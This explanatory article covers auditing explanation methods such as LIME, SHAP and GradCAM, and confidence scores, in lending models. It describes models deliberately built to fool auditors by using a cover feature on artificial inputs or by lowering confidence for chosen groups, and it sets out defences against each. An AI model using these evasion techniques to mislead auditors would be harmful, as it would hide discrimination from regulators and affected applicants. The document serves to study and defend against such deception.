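A bank can still tune the settings to its applicants as a group. Before committing to them, it can privately try many widths and penalties on past customers and keep those that make postcode look weakest. A proof would be valid even at the width where LIME gives a score of zero to the only feature of the curve z³ − z. A regulator could prescribe the settings, or at least require the bank to justify them, but somebody has to judge without help from cryptography whether they are fair.

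The bank also chooses the model. If a regression and a forest are equally accurate, it can commit to whichever has the more convenient explanations. In one case, on breast cancer data, Bordt and colleagues found that the SHAP scores of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. A proof of honest computation would be valid for either set of scores.

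Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a bank from training a model to give harmless explanations for biased decisions. They say preventing this requires a zero-knowledge proof of training. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost, a program for building decision trees. The provider proves that it trained the hidden model with a public procedure on a data set it had committed to, but it could still have chosen the data to get the model it wanted.

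Bordt and colleagues conclude that leaving the bank no discretion requires forbidding black-box models and allowing only simple ones. If black-box models are allowed, their advice to test decisions instead of explanations also works with zero-knowledge proofs. *ZK-SR117* proposes such proofs for fair-lending statistics, which would let an examiner learn, for example, how approval rates differ between groups without seeing the model. The examiner should choose the applicants for such a test, because the bank could otherwise leave out the people it treats worst.

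## What if the algorithm is honest but the model was built to mislead it?

An auditor can recompute a score correctly, using the right model, settings and data, and still get a false impression of how the bank treats its customers. LIME and SHAP calculate their scores from the model's outputs for artificial inputs, many of which describe people who don't exist. A model can process these inputs differently from the data of real people.

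Suppose the bank also records which branch each customer uses. Everyone from the marked-down district uses the district's own branch, and nobody else does, so in real data postcode and branch always have the same value. An applicant from the district with no good income and no debt scores 20, and the baseline applicant scores 50. SHAP also needs the model's output for two kinds of people the bank has never seen:

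| Postcode | Branch | Real customers? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | No | *a* |
| 0 | 1 | No | *b* |

Averaging over the two orders of switching gives the postcode score:

$$\phi_{\text{postcode}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(a-50)+(20-b)\bigr]=\frac{a-b-30}{2}$$

If the model deducts the 30 points for the postcode, *a* is 20, *b* is 50 and the score is −30. If it deducts them for the branch, *a* is 50, *b* is 20 and the score is 0. The postcode model and the branch model make the same decision about every real customer, and no letter or complaint can reveal *a* or *b* because nobody ever receives them. Both scores are truthful, and a zero-knowledge proof like ExpProof's would be valid for either model. Changing only the applicant's postcode doesn't help the auditor, because it creates an artificial person for whom the branch model still outputs 20.

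*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) describes deliberately deceptive models that Slack and colleagues built in 2020. The models used race or gender to make decisions about real people, but used a harmless *cover feature* when given artificial inputs. As a result, LIME and SHAP tended to rank the cover feature above the sensitive one.

GradCAM creates no artificial inputs, but networks with the same predictions can have different gradients. Suppose two channels of a network have equal totals in every real photograph, and in one photograph their maps are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 0). If the class score is twice the first channel's total, GradCAM gives (2, 0, 4); if it is twice the second channel's total, GradCAM gives (0, 6, 0), although the score is 6 in both cases. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki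 and Biecek, 2023) describes ways of retraining a network that change its explanations but hardly affect its predictions, and cites a study that manipulated GradCAM maps by changing a network's weights.

Their survey mentions two kinds of defence that could apply here. One constrains the network during training, which is little use against a provider who does the training. The other averages the maps from several explanation methods. In their example, the average resisted an attack that altered the photograph, but this doesn't show that it would resist an altered network.

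No defence can be complete. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that, for explanation methods with certain natural properties, someone can construct data and a model for which the method can't distinguish a fair model from an unfair one. Hinns and colleagues write that fairwashing cannot be eliminated in general. A defence can still make fairwashing harder if its assumptions hold and it works against a provider who knows about it.

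### Comparing answers to real and artificial inputs

Carmichael and Scheirer test whether a model's decisions about artificial inputs fit its decisions about similar real people. The auditor needs a collection of real cases and the model's decision on each, but no probabilities and no access to the provider's training data. For any input, the auditor finds the nearest real cases and calculates

$$\text{normality}=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

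Here *d*same is the typical distance from the input to neighbours with the same decision, and *d*other is the typical distance to neighbours with the opposite decision. If a person's refused neighbours are at a distance of 1 and their approved neighbours are at a distance of 3, the normality is 0.75 when the model refuses that person and 0.25 when it approves them.

The auditor sets aside some real cases, uses LIME or SHAP to generate variations of them, and calculates the normality of each case in both sets. The test statistic is the area between the two cumulative distributions, which is roughly the average normality of the real cases minus that of the variations. A large difference suggests that the model treats artificial inputs differently from real ones.

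Carmichael and Scheirer tried this on COMPAS, on German credit records and on Communities and Crime, a data set for predicting violent crime rates in US communities. All the models followed simple rules, and the misleading ones used one or two cover features:

| Data | LIME, ordinary model | LIME, misleading models | SHAP, ordinary model | SHAP, misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
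| German credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

For SHAP, any threshold between about 0 and 0.12 separates the misleading models from the ordinary ones. For LIME, the threshold must be between 0.11 and 0.12, and the researchers found this range after they knew which models were misleading. LIME's variations are less realistic than SHAP's, so even an ordinary model's outputs for them look somewhat odd.

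The branch example shows why a threshold may not work on other data. A person with postcode 1 and branch 0 is equally far from both kinds of real customer, so their normality is ½ whatever the model's output. If the variations contain all four combinations equally often, their average normality is 0.75, compared with 1 for real customers. This difference of 0.25 is the same for the postcode model and the branch model, and exceeds the thresholds from the experiments. An auditor would therefore need to calibrate the test with ordinary models trained on the same kind of data.

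The auditor can also use this measure to repair an explanation, by discarding variations with unusually low normality, generating replacements, and running LIME or SHAP on the resulting set. Carmichael and Scheirer judged the repair by the rank correlation between the explanation and the features the model actually used. This correlation can't reach 1 here because an explanation also ranks the unused features. On COMPAS with two cover features, LIME's correlation fell from 0.31 for the ordinary model to 0.10 for the misleading one, and the repair brought it back to 0.31. SHAP's fell from 0.29 to 0.24 and recovered only to 0.26.

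The test needs little data. On COMPAS, the results became steady at about 1,000 artificial inputs, and the normality measure worked almost as well with a tenth of the real cases. But the test has been tried only on models of the 2020 design, which their builders had not adapted to evade it. Carmichael and Scheirer did not consider a provider who misleads the algorithm only occasionally, and they point to Schneider and colleagues' finding that infrequent falsification is hard to detect. They also advise auditors to limit how often they query the model so that the provider doesn't become suspicious.

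### Making the artificial inputs realistic

If the artificial inputs look like real people, a model can't treat the two differently. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) use house prices as an example in *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception*. To explain the prediction for a large house, SHAP may combine its size with the price of a small one, and a model can easily recognise the result as artificial. They replaced the standard sampling with programs that learn how features go together and generate new cases that follow those patterns.

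They also tested providers who had prepared their models for the same kind of realistic sampling. The table gives the share of cases in which the explanation ranked the sensitive feature first, for the generator that worked best overall (a random forest) and models with one cover feature:

| Data and algorithm | Standard sampling | Realistic sampling, unprepared provider | Realistic sampling, prepared provider |
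|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| COMPAS, SHAP | 43% | 93% | 20% |
| German credit, LIME | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| German credit, SHAP | 10% | 28% | 0% |
| Communities and Crime, LIME | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Communities and Crime, SHAP | 18% | 24% | 0% |

LIME benefited more because the generator creates complete new people for it. SHAP still combines some of the applicant's values with generated ones, and the mixture may be impossible even if both sources are realistic. LIME's failure on Communities and Crime probably has to do with the many features that are shares of a whole, such as the percentages of different ethnic groups. The generators are unlikely to learn that these must add up to 100%, but a model can learn to recognise cases where they don't.

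Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja argue that a few revealing explanations would be enough to alert an inspector, so even 20% is useful. Preparing for realistic sampling also has a drawback for the provider. On COMPAS, the model prepared for realistic SHAP used race for only about 43% of real defendants, because it classified the others as artificial. Some of the explanations that didn't rank race first were therefore correct.

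A repaired algorithm differs from the one the provider said it used. In tests on ordinary models, realistic sampling hardly changed SHAP's scores but changed LIME's considerably. A difference between a bank's LIME scores and the repaired ones therefore doesn't show that the bank reported false scores. An auditor should first run the stated algorithm to check the reported scores, then run the repaired one to look for signs that the model is misleading.

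### Knockoffs

Blesch, Wright and Watson (2023), in *Unfooling SHAP and SAGE*, address the problem of impossible mixtures with *knockoffs*, which are artificial copies of a person's features. Swapping any of the original features for their copies leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged, so the mixtures SHAP creates are statistically indistinguishable from real people. Knockoffs also save computation, because one set works for every subset of features.

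The branch example shows how knockoffs can hide a feature's effect. A knockoff of the applicant from the district must also have postcode 1 and branch 1, because with any other values, some swap would produce a person who can't exist. SHAP then compares the applicant with an exact copy, so both features score 0 even though the model deducts 30 points. When features depend on each other less than in this extreme case, the scores shrink but don't disappear. Blesch and colleagues warn that knockoffs tend to produce smaller scores because each copy depends on all of the person's features.

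They tested the method on German credit records with a model that used gender for all 99 test applicants. Standard SHAP mostly ranked the cover feature first, but SHAP with ten knockoffs per applicant ranked gender first for most of them.

Blesch and colleagues then adapted the misleading model to knockoffs. When the model reliably recognised real applicants, SHAP revealed its use of gender. When the researchers adjusted it until SHAP scored the cover feature higher, it mistook many real applicants for artificial ones and stopped using gender for them. They conclude that a provider must use a fair model to pass an audit that uses knockoffs.

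That conclusion requires exact knockoffs, but in practice software has to estimate them from data. The test with a prepared provider covered one data set of 1,000 people, and a data set like Communities and Crime could be much harder. Knockoffs also don't prevent another method the researchers mention, in which a provider adds features correlated with the sensitive one so that SHAP spreads its score over several features.

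### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) combine LIME and SHAP by multiplying the two scores for each feature, because they had noticed that the algorithms fail under different conditions. They used the F1 score, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well a model recognises artificial inputs. SHAP's explanations deteriorated gradually from an F1 of about 0.45, while LIME's held up until about 0.7 and collapsed above 0.8.

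On COMPAS, the product identified the important feature with an accuracy above 0.8 until the F1 reached about 0.75, and then deteriorated more gradually than LIME. But the product is hard to interpret as a relevance score. Chauhan and colleagues write that SHAP scores lie between 0 and 1, which is not true in general. Both algorithms give the loan applicant scores of +20, −10 and −30, so the products are 400, 100 and 900, which have lost their signs and are no longer in credit score points. And if one algorithm correctly gives a feature −30 but the other is misled into giving it 0, the product is 0. An auditor would learn more by comparing the two scores and investigating any large difference.

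The researchers used models built to mislead either LIME or SHAP. They acknowledge that they did not build one to mislead the combination, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work against a provider who expects it.

### Using only real decisions

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, published in August, do without artificial inputs altogether. Their method measures how much knowing a feature's value helps to predict the model's decision, an idea that also underlies the test Rawal proposed in 2025. It takes recorded decisions and fits one function *f*ⱼ per feature so that, for every subset *J* of the features,

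$$C(x)\approx F\Bigl(G+\sum_{j\in J} f_j(x_j)\Bigr)$$

Here *C(x)* is the model's output for person *x*, and *G* determines the prediction when nothing is known about the person. *F* leaves the sum unchanged for a numerical output and converts it into a probability for a yes-or-no decision. The value *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) is the feature's score. The software hides random features during fitting, so each *f*ⱼ has to be useful when other features are missing.

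Suppose half of the bank's customers live in the marked-down district and score 20, while the other half score 50, so the average is 35. If the software hides each feature half of the time and minimises the squared error, postcode and branch each get −10 for someone from the district. The scores are the same for the postcode model and the branch model, because the calculation does not use *a* or *b*. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) sets a similar standard for measures of explanation quality. If several models use the same feature to make the same decisions about real people, a good measure should rate the same explanation best for all of them.

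Rawal and colleagues ran ten experiments with models built to mislead LIME or SHAP. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the sensitive feature first:

| Data and number of cover features | LIME | Rule of Thumb, same model | SHAP | Rule of Thumb, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| COMPAS, 1 | 0% | 100% | 1.9% | 100% |
| COMPAS, 2 | 0.3% | 100% | 35.0% | 100% |
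| Communities and Crime, 1 | 0% | 89.5% | 4.0% | 90.5% |
| Communities and Crime, 2 | 0% | 91.0% | 1.0% | 90.0% |

LIME and SHAP each ranked the sensitive feature first in at most 4% of cases, except in one experiment where SHAP did so in 35%. Even there, SHAP more often ranked a cover feature first. Rule of Thumb never ranked a cover feature first, and its errors on Communities and Crime all involved other features.

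Standard SHAP ranked race first for 43% of defendants in the COMPAS test by Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, compared with 1.9% here, although both tests used one cover feature. How well a misleading model hides its bias evidently depends a lot on the details of the experiment. The ten experiments were also easy for a method based on prediction, because the sensitive feature alone determined the decisions about real people. A real credit model might use dozens of features and give the district only a little weight.

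The new method also suits auditors who can't run the model. Rawal and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act gives authorities access to data sets but normally not the right to try new inputs. They also repeated an audit of Amazon's product recommendations by the news organisation The Markup, which had trained a substitute model and explained it with SHAP. Substitutes with similar accuracy ranked the features differently. Rule of Thumb needed no substitute. Its top-ranked feature was whether Amazon owned the brand, followed by whether Amazon sold the product. This avoids arguments about which substitute to use, but nobody outside Amazon can check whether the ranking is right.

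None of the ten models was built to mislead Rule of Thumb. A bank that wanted to mislead it would have to change its real decisions or falsify the records of them, so the auditor again needs records that the bank can't alter or select.

A high score also doesn't prove that the model uses a feature. If a bank's model favours higher incomes and doesn't use postcodes, but people in one district earn less, the postcode still helps to predict the decision. Rule of Thumb can then give that postcode a negative score. To find out whether the bank marks down the district itself, the auditor has to compare applicants with the same income and debts who live in different districts.

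## How can a confidence score be falsified and checked?

A bank can report every relevance score correctly and still falsify the confidence score. Suppose its model gives an applicant a 95% probability of repaying, compared with 70% for the average customer. The SHAP scores for that probability are +0.20 for income, −0.05 for debt and +0.10 for postcode. The bank could send the applicant these scores but report a confidence of 60%, and use the apparent doubt to justify a long manual review. It could also discourage an appeal by claiming 99% confidence in a borderline refusal.

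Relevance scores also have uncertainty. When an auditor compared a refused applicant with 100 random customers, postcode scored −24 with a standard error of 1.2, so the 95% interval runs from about −26.4 to −21.6. The bank could misreport this uncertainty without changing the reasons or the scores. Reporting −24 ± 30 may make it seem that postcode didn't count at all, while reporting −24 ± 0.1 makes an estimate from 100 customers look exact.

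The uncertainty in an explanation's scores doesn't show how uncertain the model's prediction is, or vice versa. Exact SHAP has no sampling error even when the prediction is uncertain, while LIME can give imprecise scores for a high-confidence prediction if it uses few variations of the input. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that explaining an uncertain prediction can give people false confidence in it.

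### Does the confidence match the relevance scores?

The SHAP sum rule exposes the false 60% confidence. The average output plus the three relevance scores is 0.70 + 0.20 − 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.95, which is 35 percentage points above the displayed confidence. To hide the mismatch, the bank would also have to falsify a relevance score or claim that the average is 35%.

This comparison works only if SHAP explains the probability that the bank displays. For XGBoost classifiers, SHAP explains log-odds by default, according to the library's documentation. The average and the scores then add up to 2.94 for this applicant, and the reader has to convert that sum into a probability: 1/(1 + e^−2.94) = 0.95. Converting each score separately and adding the results gives a meaningless number.

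As with the relevance scores themselves, LIME allows only a weaker version of this check and GradCAM allows none.

The sum check also can't detect a false score if the bank changes the model itself to output 60%. Accurate SHAP scores for the changed model add up to 60%, and a proof that the bank ran that model correctly would be valid. Only the outcomes can show that 60% is too low.

### Comparing confidence with outcomes

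Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a perfectly calibrated model as one that is right with probability *p* whenever it reports a confidence of *p*. To measure departures from this, an auditor sorts the predictions into *M* ranges of confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and calculates the *expected calibration error*:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

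Here *B*ₘ is the set of predictions in range *m*, acc is the share of them that are correct, conf is their average confidence, and *n* is the total number of predictions.

Suppose a model is right about 95 of 100 selected people but reports 60% confidence for them. Another 300 people get the same confidence, and for them it is correct:

| Test group | People | Correct predictions | Confidence | Gap |
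|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected people | 100 | 95 (95%) | 60% | 0.35 |
| Others | 300 | 180 (60%) | 60% | 0 |
| Both together | 400 | 275 (68.75%) | 60% | 0.0875 |

Pooling the groups reduces the gap from 0.35 to about 0.09. If the test also includes 3,600 people with perfectly calibrated predictions in other ranges, the ECE is only 0.009. The *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap in any range, is still 0.0875 because other ranges don't dilute it, although pooling groups within a range does. If the model were right about only 145 of the 300 others, the errors would cancel completely and the pooled gap would be zero.

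An auditor who suspects that the bank understates its confidence in people from one district should therefore test that district separately. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) calculates the ECE within each group and reports the worst result. Results for very small groups are unreliable. With ten people and a true rate of 60%, the standard error is 0.15, so even a large gap may be due to chance. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), apparently significant differences between groups disappeared after the researchers corrected a flaw in how they estimated the calibration error.

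### Which groups should the auditor test?

Testing many groups causes false alarms, as checking many scores does. Looking for the worst groups and then testing them on the same data causes more. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) form groups on one part of the data and test them on another. They require at least 100 test cases per group in most of their tests, label smaller groups as untested, and widen the intervals to allow for the number of groups. A group without an alarm may still be miscalibrated if its interval is wide.

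They tried this on synthetic data from a study of an algorithm that selects patients for extra care. Read as a forecast of chronic conditions, the algorithm's score predicted an average of 1.35 per patient, close to the actual 1.36. But it predicted 0.78 too few for the sickest third and between 0.19 and 0.72 too many for the four healthier groups, and these errors cancelled out in the overall average.

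Their groups consist of people who are similar in the features that predict the outcome. This is a weakness when a provider selects people by a feature unrelated to the outcome. In simulations with such an error, groups learned from the model's own mistakes usually located it better. An auditor should therefore add groups that the bank might have a motive to treat differently, even if they repay equally often.

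A calibration test also can't show whether the bank withheld something it knew. Suppose 50 people each have a 95% chance of repaying and another 50 each have a 25% chance. A model that reports 60% for all 100 is perfectly calibrated, although the bank could have told the safe borrowers from the risky ones. An auditor would notice only by testing the two groups separately.

Confidence is harder to check in lending, because nobody learns whether a person would have repaid a loan they never got. If the bank uses low confidence as a reason to refuse loans, it also prevents the repayments that would prove the confidence false. The auditor then needs repayment records from before the change or from another lender.

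### Auditing confidence without seeing the model

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers a lender that wants to discourage certain applicants without refusing them. The lender lowers the model's confidence for these people, declares their cases uncertain and sends them through a burdensome review. Regulators see few refusals, and the model's accuracy doesn't reveal the manipulation because its predictions are still right.

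The researchers' audit uses zero-knowledge proofs, so the lender can keep its model secret. The lender commits to the model, and the auditor supplies test cases with known outcomes. The lender proves what the model predicts for each case, then proves that the gap between confidence and accuracy in every confidence range is below a published limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed. The lender must also prove that real applicants' confidence scores come from the same model.

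To test the audit, the researchers lowered the confidence of five models for a selected group. In the credit data, the group was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. In the Adult income data, it was married people in professional jobs. The image models were less confident about willows (CIFAR-100) and about the age of white men (UTKFace). Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in every case, but calibration got worse:

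| Data | Selected group | ECE before | ECE after | Gap at the lowered confidence | Proof time per test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 5.3% | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.372 | 0.03 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0% | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.585 | under 333 seconds |
| UTKFace | 22.9% | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.329 | 333 seconds |
| Credit | 2.2% | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.42 seconds |
| Adult | 8.4% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.092 | 0.73 seconds |

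The credit result resembles the worked example. The model was altered to give a confidence of about 60% for the selected group, but it was right about 94% of them, a gap of 0.34. The measured gap in that confidence range was only 0.11, presumably because the range also included people outside the group.

Rabanser and colleagues mention an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03 as a realistic allowance for unintentional imperfections. The altered credit and income models would both pass a test of overall ECE with a limit of 0.03, so it matters that the audit checks each confidence range. But the same limit is too strict for a range with few people. With 100 people and a correct confidence of 60%, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 0.03 between confidence and accuracy about half the time.

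The rise in ECE for CIFAR-100 is too large to come from the willows alone. Changing the confidence of 1% of the cases can raise the ECE by at most 0.02, but it rose by 0.116. The retraining probably changed the confidence of other images too. A provider who avoided this side effect would be harder to catch using the overall ECE.

At the measured speed, proofs on the researchers' laptop would take about an hour for the 9,000 credit cases and about 18 days for the 4,741 faces.

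### What the calibration audit can miss

The audit can't detect an altered group that is missing from the test data. As the researchers removed more of the selected group from the test data, the evidence of the alteration weakened. Some remained, probably because the models had also become less confident about similar cases.

Slight alterations are also harder to detect. In the credit data, the gap fell from 0.114 to 0.073 when the target confidence was about 75%, and to 0.042 when it was about 90%. But slight alterations are less useful to a dishonest lender. The selected people's confidence overlaps more with everyone else's, so a rule that sends uncertain cases to review would flag many other applicants too.

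A model can also fail the audit when nobody has falsified its scores. Guo and colleagues found that a network with 110 layers was much more confident than it was accurate, while an older network with five layers was well calibrated. They suggest that a large network keeps lowering its training loss by becoming more confident, even after it classifies nearly all the training examples correctly. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate further. Overconfidence across the whole model looks like this common fault, whereas underconfidence in a single group needs a more specific explanation. To tell them apart, the auditor has to look at the signed gaps between confidence and accuracy, because the ECE uses only their absolute values.

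### How uncertain is a relevance score?

An interval for a relevance score means little unless the provider states what was varied to produce it. The interval for the postcode score of −24 came from varying the choice of background customers. KernelSHAP adds uncertainty by choosing feature subsets at random, and retraining the model on other data would add more. An interval that covers only one of these sources can be correct and still make the score look more certain than it is.

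Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, measure the uncertainty from the choice of subsets by calculating several independent estimates from smaller samples. If estimates from *m* subsets vary by a known amount, the variance with *n* subsets is approximately

$$\text{Var}_n\approx\frac{m}{n}\,\text{Var}_m$$

If estimates from 1,000 subsets have a standard deviation of 2 points, using 16,000 subsets reduces it to 0.5 points and gives a 95% interval of about ±1 point. Covert and Lee suggest stopping sampling when the largest standard deviation is, for example, 1% of the difference between the highest and lowest scores. For scores ranging from −30 to +20, this threshold is 0.5 points.

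The sum rule also limits these uncertainties. KernelSHAP's total is fixed for given background data, so the scores' sampling errors must add up to zero. One score's standard deviation therefore can't exceed the sum of the others'. If a bank reports standard deviations of 0.1 for income, 0.1 for debt and 5 for postcode, at least one is false.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, calculate intervals from a single run. Their BayesLIME and BayesSHAP treat the model's output for a variation *z* as a linear prediction plus a random error:

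$$f(z)=\phi^{\top}z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

Here φ is the list of relevance scores and π is the weight of the variation, so variations with a low weight may fit less well. The method starts with a *prior*, an assumption about which scores are plausible, and updates it with the model's outputs. The result is a probability distribution for each score, and a 95% *credible interval* contains 95% of that probability. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many variations.

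A narrow interval shows only that the algorithm has estimated its line precisely. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that the line may still be a poor fit for a strongly curved model, and they expect their methods to remain vulnerable to models built to mislead LIME and SHAP.

### Testing the intervals

If the intervals are accurate, 95% of them should contain the score from a much larger calculation. Slack and colleagues tested this by comparing intervals calculated from 100 variations with scores calculated from 10,000. Depending on the data, 91.4% to 97.2% of BayesLIME's intervals and 87.9% to 98.4% of BayesSHAP's contained the score from the larger calculation. The researchers call both methods well calibrated, but at 87.9% the intervals miss the score more than twice as often as they should. Strong priors also made the intervals unreliable, so an auditor has to know which prior the provider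 used.

An auditor with access to the model can run the same test on the bank's reported intervals. For each of 200 applicants, the auditor recomputes one score with far more samples and checks whether it falls inside the bank's interval. The auditor uses only one score per applicant because the errors within an explanation are related. If the intervals are correct, about 190 scores should fall inside, with a standard error of 3. If the bank has halved every interval, only about 135 will. If it has made them much too wide, all 200 will, which would happen with correct intervals less than once in 20,000 audits.

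The larger calculation has to be a good reference. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests its intervals on further runs of the same method, and notes that this test does not compare them with the true distribution of explanations. If every run uses the same biased background sample, the intervals can pass such a test even though they all miss the truthful score.

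Intervals are less dependable without access to the model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (2023) found that BayesLIME's intervals contained the right value less than 80% of the time in this setting, unless they were impractically wide. The paper's own method, which recalculates the explanation on many random resamples of the available data, came closer to the intended rate.
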